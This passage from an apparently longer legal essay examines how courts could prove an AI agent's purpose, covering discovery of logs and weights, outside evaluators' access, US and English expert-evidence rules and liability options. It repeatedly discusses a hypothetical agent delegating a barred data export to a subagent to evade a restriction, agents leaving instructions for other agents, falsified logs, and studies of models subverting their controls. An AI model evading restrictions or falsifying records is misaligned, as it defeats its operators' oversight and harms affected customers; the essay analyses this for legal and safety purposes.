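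American litigants must keep relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and a judge can order them to keep more. In May 2025 a judge handling copyright claims by *The New York Times* and other publishers ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT's output logs, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its privacy promises to those users. The duty to keep new logs ended that September, but the court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

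The publishers wanted to know what ChatGPT had written, which logs can show. To find out why an agent acted, an expert would need a court order that also covered the weights, the permissions in force at the time and any summaries that had replaced earlier text. The order would not need to cover activations, because the expert could recompute them.

A developer will probably object that its weights are a trade secret. American courts can order the disclosure of trade secrets, but they often let only lawyers and experts see them. Courts have disagreed about whether criminal defendants should get access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples. In 2015 a California appeal court let the developer keep the code secret. In 2021 a New Jersey court ordered access under a confidentiality order, because the defendant needed the code to challenge the program's reliability.

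A model's weights are valuable and easy to copy, so a judge might require the opposing expert to run the model on the developer's computers. The developer could then see which tests its opponent ran, unless the court appointed someone neutral to operate the system.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

A few outsiders already have access of this kind. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team began to receive "employee-like access" in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic keeps some information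 private on the grounds that it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

Redactions can prevent readers from checking a conclusion. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed information.

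A British parliamentary committee has objected to redactions in another METR report, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic declined to give the committee the full text because the missing material could help other developers move faster. Byrne (2026) asked on 4 December for a confidential copy within a week, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. A court could order that kind of limited disclosure.

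METR's separate investigation of Anthropic's four incidents is closer to what a litigant would want. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic lets its employees share confidential information with METR. Anthropic has also published the whole Mythos 5 transcript. Outsiders can use it to check how Anthropic interpreted the model's reasoning, but they can't check the activation readings without the model's weights.

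OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and whether anyone could detect reasoning about such subversion. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

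OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

These evaluators don't work for a court, and their agreements may not cover the incident in dispute. An American judge can also cancel a subpoena that demands an opinion from an expert whom neither side has hired. The evaluators' published reports may therefore be most useful to a litigant as a guide to which records to request.

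Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also restrict a model's sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these evaluations are for checking compliance with the Act and investigating systemic risks. Officials must protect trade secrets, so a private litigant has no automatic right to what they find.

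### The American tests for expert evidence

Suppose an expert obtains access and concludes that the agent delegated the export to evade the bar. In an American federal court, the judge must decide under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence whether a jury may hear that opinion. The party offering it has to show that, more likely than not:

1. the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury
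2. the opinion rests on sufficient facts or data
3. it is the product of reliable principles and methods
4. it reflects a reliable application of them to the case

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested factors for judging the reliability of expert testimony. Peer review is one, and the table applies the others to evidence about an agent's purpose. Judges can weigh the factors differently from case to case.

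| Factor | Interpreting a transcript | Resampling | Activation readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Researchers have planted hints and checked whether the reasoning mentions them | Anyone with the model and transcript can repeat the runs | Researchers have tested some tools on models with planted aims |
| Error rate | Varies greatly with the task | Chance variation is easy to calculate, but nobody knows how often the method gives the wrong purpose | Unknown for real incidents |
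| Standards | No agreed method | No agreed rule on where to restart or what to change | No agreed choice of tool, layer or threshold |
| Acceptance | Widely used, with known gaps | Developers and the UK AI Security Institute use it | Used for leads and as support for other evidence |

A transcript is a record, not an expert opinion, so a party can offer it with proof that it is genuine. The hearsay rule probably would not exclude the agent's written reasoning, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, gives this reason in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026).

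An expert who interprets the transcript may face a different objection, that jurors can draw inferences about purpose themselves. A federal judge excluded expert opinions about a manufacturer's motives for this reason in 2004, in litigation over the diabetes drug Rezulin. Jurors can read an agent's transcript, but they may treat the agent's written reasoning as if it were a person's private thoughts. An expert could help by explaining what written reasoning tends to leave out, without giving an opinion on the agent's purpose.

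Resampling comes closest to meeting the tests. An expert could report how often Agent A delegated with and without the export bar in the earlier invented example. A judge might admit those figures but exclude the conclusion that the agent meant to evade the bar in the run under investigation. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between it and the data is too great.

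A court today would probably reject activation readings offered as proof of an AI's purpose. American courts have considered similar evidence from human brains. In *United States v. Semrau* (2012), a psychologist accused of billing fraud offered brain scans as evidence that he had acted in good faith. One scan suggested that he was being deceptive, but the expert blamed fatigue and scanned him again, with a more favorable result. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the evidence, partly because nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory.

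Researchers could measure how often experts misjudge an AI agent's purpose, as others have measured how often fingerprint examiners make mistakes. In a 2011 study, 169 examiners compared prints whose source the researchers knew. They wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons of prints from different people, and wrongly ruled one out in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same person. A comparable study would need many agents, some that delegate to get past a rule and some that delegate for other reasons, and experts who didn't know which were which.

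It would have to be fairly large. Suppose the experts examined 60 innocent agents and accused none of them. If the true rate of false accusations were 5%, the chance of such a clean result would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05

At the usual 95% confidence level, the study would therefore rule out rates much above 5%, but not a rate of 3% or 4%. The result would apply only to agents and tasks like those in the study.

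### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert testifies. But a party could offer an AI tool's output through a technician who ran the tool and knew nothing about its reliability. A natural language autoencoder's description of an agent's activations could reach a jury this way. The committee drafted Rule 707 to stop parties from using this route to avoid Rule 702's reliability tests.

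After public comment, the committee revised the rule in May 2026 but did not send it forward. The new draft applies Rule 702's four requirements to AI output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, might be enough. The party would also have to give the other side notice.

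Under Furman's draft commentary, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether others can reproduce its output. They should also ask whether the opposing party and independent evaluators have access to the system. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the output, unless validation studies show a low error rate.

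Some commentators told the committee that there was no problem to solve yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Proskauer, a law firm, reports that the committee above Furman's decided in June to take no action for now. Furman's committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, a submission from LCJ, a group that represents corporate defendants.

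Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years, even if officials revive the project.

The draft might not cover an agent's own answers. A person who explains their own decision testifies as an ordinary witness, not an expert, so a court could treat an agent's explanation of a handover as outside the rule. A companion draft on deepfakes, also on hold, could matter more for transcripts. If an opponent produced enough evidence that generative AI had fabricated an item, the party offering it would have to prove that it was more likely than not authentic. The wording seems broad enough to include a log that an agent had falsified.

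### The English approach

English civil courts control expert evidence mainly by requiring parties to get permission to use it. An expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the client. In *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016), the UK Supreme Court asked whether the evidence would help the court, whether the witness had the necessary knowledge and was impartial, and whether a reliable body of knowledge supported the opinion. The case was a Scottish appeal, but English judges also cite it.

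English judges usually decide civil cases without a jury, so they can hear a doubtful method and give it little weight. Tax tribunals can also admit evidence that an ordinary civil court would exclude. An English court or tribunal might therefore admit an activation reading that an American jury would not be allowed to hear, though that would not make the reading more persuasive.

Courts in England also presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers using figures from its faulty Horizon accounting system, and in 2025 the government began to reconsider how the presumption works in criminal cases. A judge should be especially cautious about applying the presumption to a transcript that the agent could have altered.

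### Challenging a reading

An opposing expert can often do more damage by repeating the analysis than by criticising it in general terms. Suppose the customers' expert examines 40 re-runs and finds that in 12 of them, an autoencoder's description of the agent's activations mentions getting round the export bar. The company's expert applies the same tool to 40 handovers that the company had expressly authorised, with the same export bar in the agent's instructions. Ten of the descriptions mention getting round the bar. (These numbers are invented.) The likelihood ratio is

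(12/40) ÷ (10/40) = 1.2

Someone who had thought evasion and innocence equally likely should now think evasion only about 55% likely. The tool may have been responding mainly to the words in the instructions.

The company's expert could also repeat the test on another layer, or with an autoencoder trained separately on the same model. If the new descriptions never mentioned evasion, the first result might be an accident of the first tool's training. But neither agreement nor disagreement would prove whether the first reading was right. The two sets of descriptions might agree because both repeated the instructions, or differ because the second tool missed something.

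The expert should also reword the questions and edits that produced the result, because Mythos 5 reacted very differently to hints that its target was real than to a plain statement that it was. A party that presented only one of those results would mislead the court.

It also matters how many analyses each side tried. If a tool wrongly signals evasion 5% of the time and an expert runs 20 independent analyses of an innocent agent, the chance of at least one false signal is

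1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

American discovery rules usually protect the work of a consulting expert who does not testify, so a party could hire several experts and call only the one with the most helpful result. A judge could reduce this risk by having both sides agree on the main tests before anyone runs them. The agreement would help little unless both sides' experts had the same access to the model.

### When the agent's purpose matters to liability

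Customers cannot sue the database agent itself. Mukherjee and Chang point out that AI systems have no legal personality, and that Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting it. The defendant will be a person or a company, and courts will usually ask what that defendant knew, intended or should have done.

If an employee told the agent to get the file by any route, hoping that it would use the subagent, the employee's purpose matters most. The transcript would be valuable because it contains the instruction. Criminal law already treats someone who commits a crime through an innocent agent, such as a young child, as the offender, and does not require proof that the child had a criminal purpose.

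If nobody gave such an instruction, a court might look to the person who built the system. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault led automated programs to trade cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's highest court had to decide whether the side that profited had known that the other was trading by mistake. It examined the programmer's knowledge, because the program did only what he had written it to do. That reasoning is harder to apply to an agent that works out its own plan.

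A court could instead attribute the agent's purpose to the company, as American courts often attribute an employee's intent to an employer. The court would then have to decide whether an agent can have a purpose in the legal sense. A test based on the purpose of the arrangement might avoid that question. If an agent had designed a conduit, its transcript could show why the plan included an intermediary, as the planners' documents did in *BlackRock*.

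The company itself might want to prove that its agent was evading the export bar, to show that the agent broke the company's own rule. This defence often fails when an employer raises it about a human employee. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver blocked a rival's bus although his employer had forbidden it, and the employer was still liable. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that they could not have foreseen the harm. Proof of evasion might also help the company in a claim against the developer.

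Negligence claims depend on what the company should have foreseen and prevented. Resampling is more useful for these claims than for proving purpose, because the relevant fact is how often the agent gets round restrictions. If the company had seen test results showing that its agent often delegated barred jobs, but still let the subagent export records, the customers would not need to prove why the agent delegated on that occasion.

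### Avoiding the need to prove purpose

Legislatures and courts could also write rules that do not depend on an agent's actual purpose. Under an objective test, a judge would ask what a reasonable observer would conclude from the permissions, the instructions and the route the file took. The judge would not need the model's weights or a theory of machine intention. But the outcome would depend on how the judge described the handover, just as the outcome in *PepsiCo* depended on how the judges described the contract. Companies that used subagents for ordinary reasons might lose because their logs looked suspicious.

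A presumption could put more pressure on the party that holds the records. For example, a court could presume evasion if an agent was barred from doing a job and a subagent did it and returned the result to the agent. The company could rebut this by showing that it had authorised the delegation or that the agent delegated such jobs whether or not it was barred from doing them.

The EU has adopted a similar idea for defective products. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can rebut this. The directive covers defects that harm individuals and doesn't address purpose, but a rule about purpose could use the same method.

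Under such a presumption, innocent parties may lose because they cannot explain what happened. A small company, for example, may have bought its agent from a developer that refuses to share the agent's full reasoning or weights. A fair presumption would distinguish records that a party failed to keep from records it never had. The presumption would also encourage companies to store more records, including their users' private conversations, as OpenAI had to do under the 2025 order.

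Another option is strict liability, which would make the company pay for its subagents' actions whatever the reason for a handover. Mukherjee and Chang describe a Roman precedent in which liability did not depend on the slave's purpose. A master was fully liable for a transaction he had ordered a slave to make, but if the slave was managing a fund the master had provided, the master was liable only up to the fund's value. A modern version would compensate victims more reliably, but companies would have to pay even if they had taken every reasonable precaution.

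A flat ban would be the easiest rule to apply. A company or regulator could forbid agents from delegating any export of customer records, and software could enforce much of the ban by giving subagents the same restrictions as the agent that started them. An investigator would only have to prove that the delegation happened. But the ban would stop an agent from passing the job to a specialist with better security checks, which might be the safest way to do it.

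The ban would also need to define delegation, and agents could get round the definition. If it covered only direct assignments, for example, an agent could leave instructions for whichever agents found them, as one did in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, or write a program that exported the records later. Legislators could also ban indirect ways of getting the same result, but if that rule applied only to acts meant to evade the ban, a court would again have to decide what the agent's purpose was.
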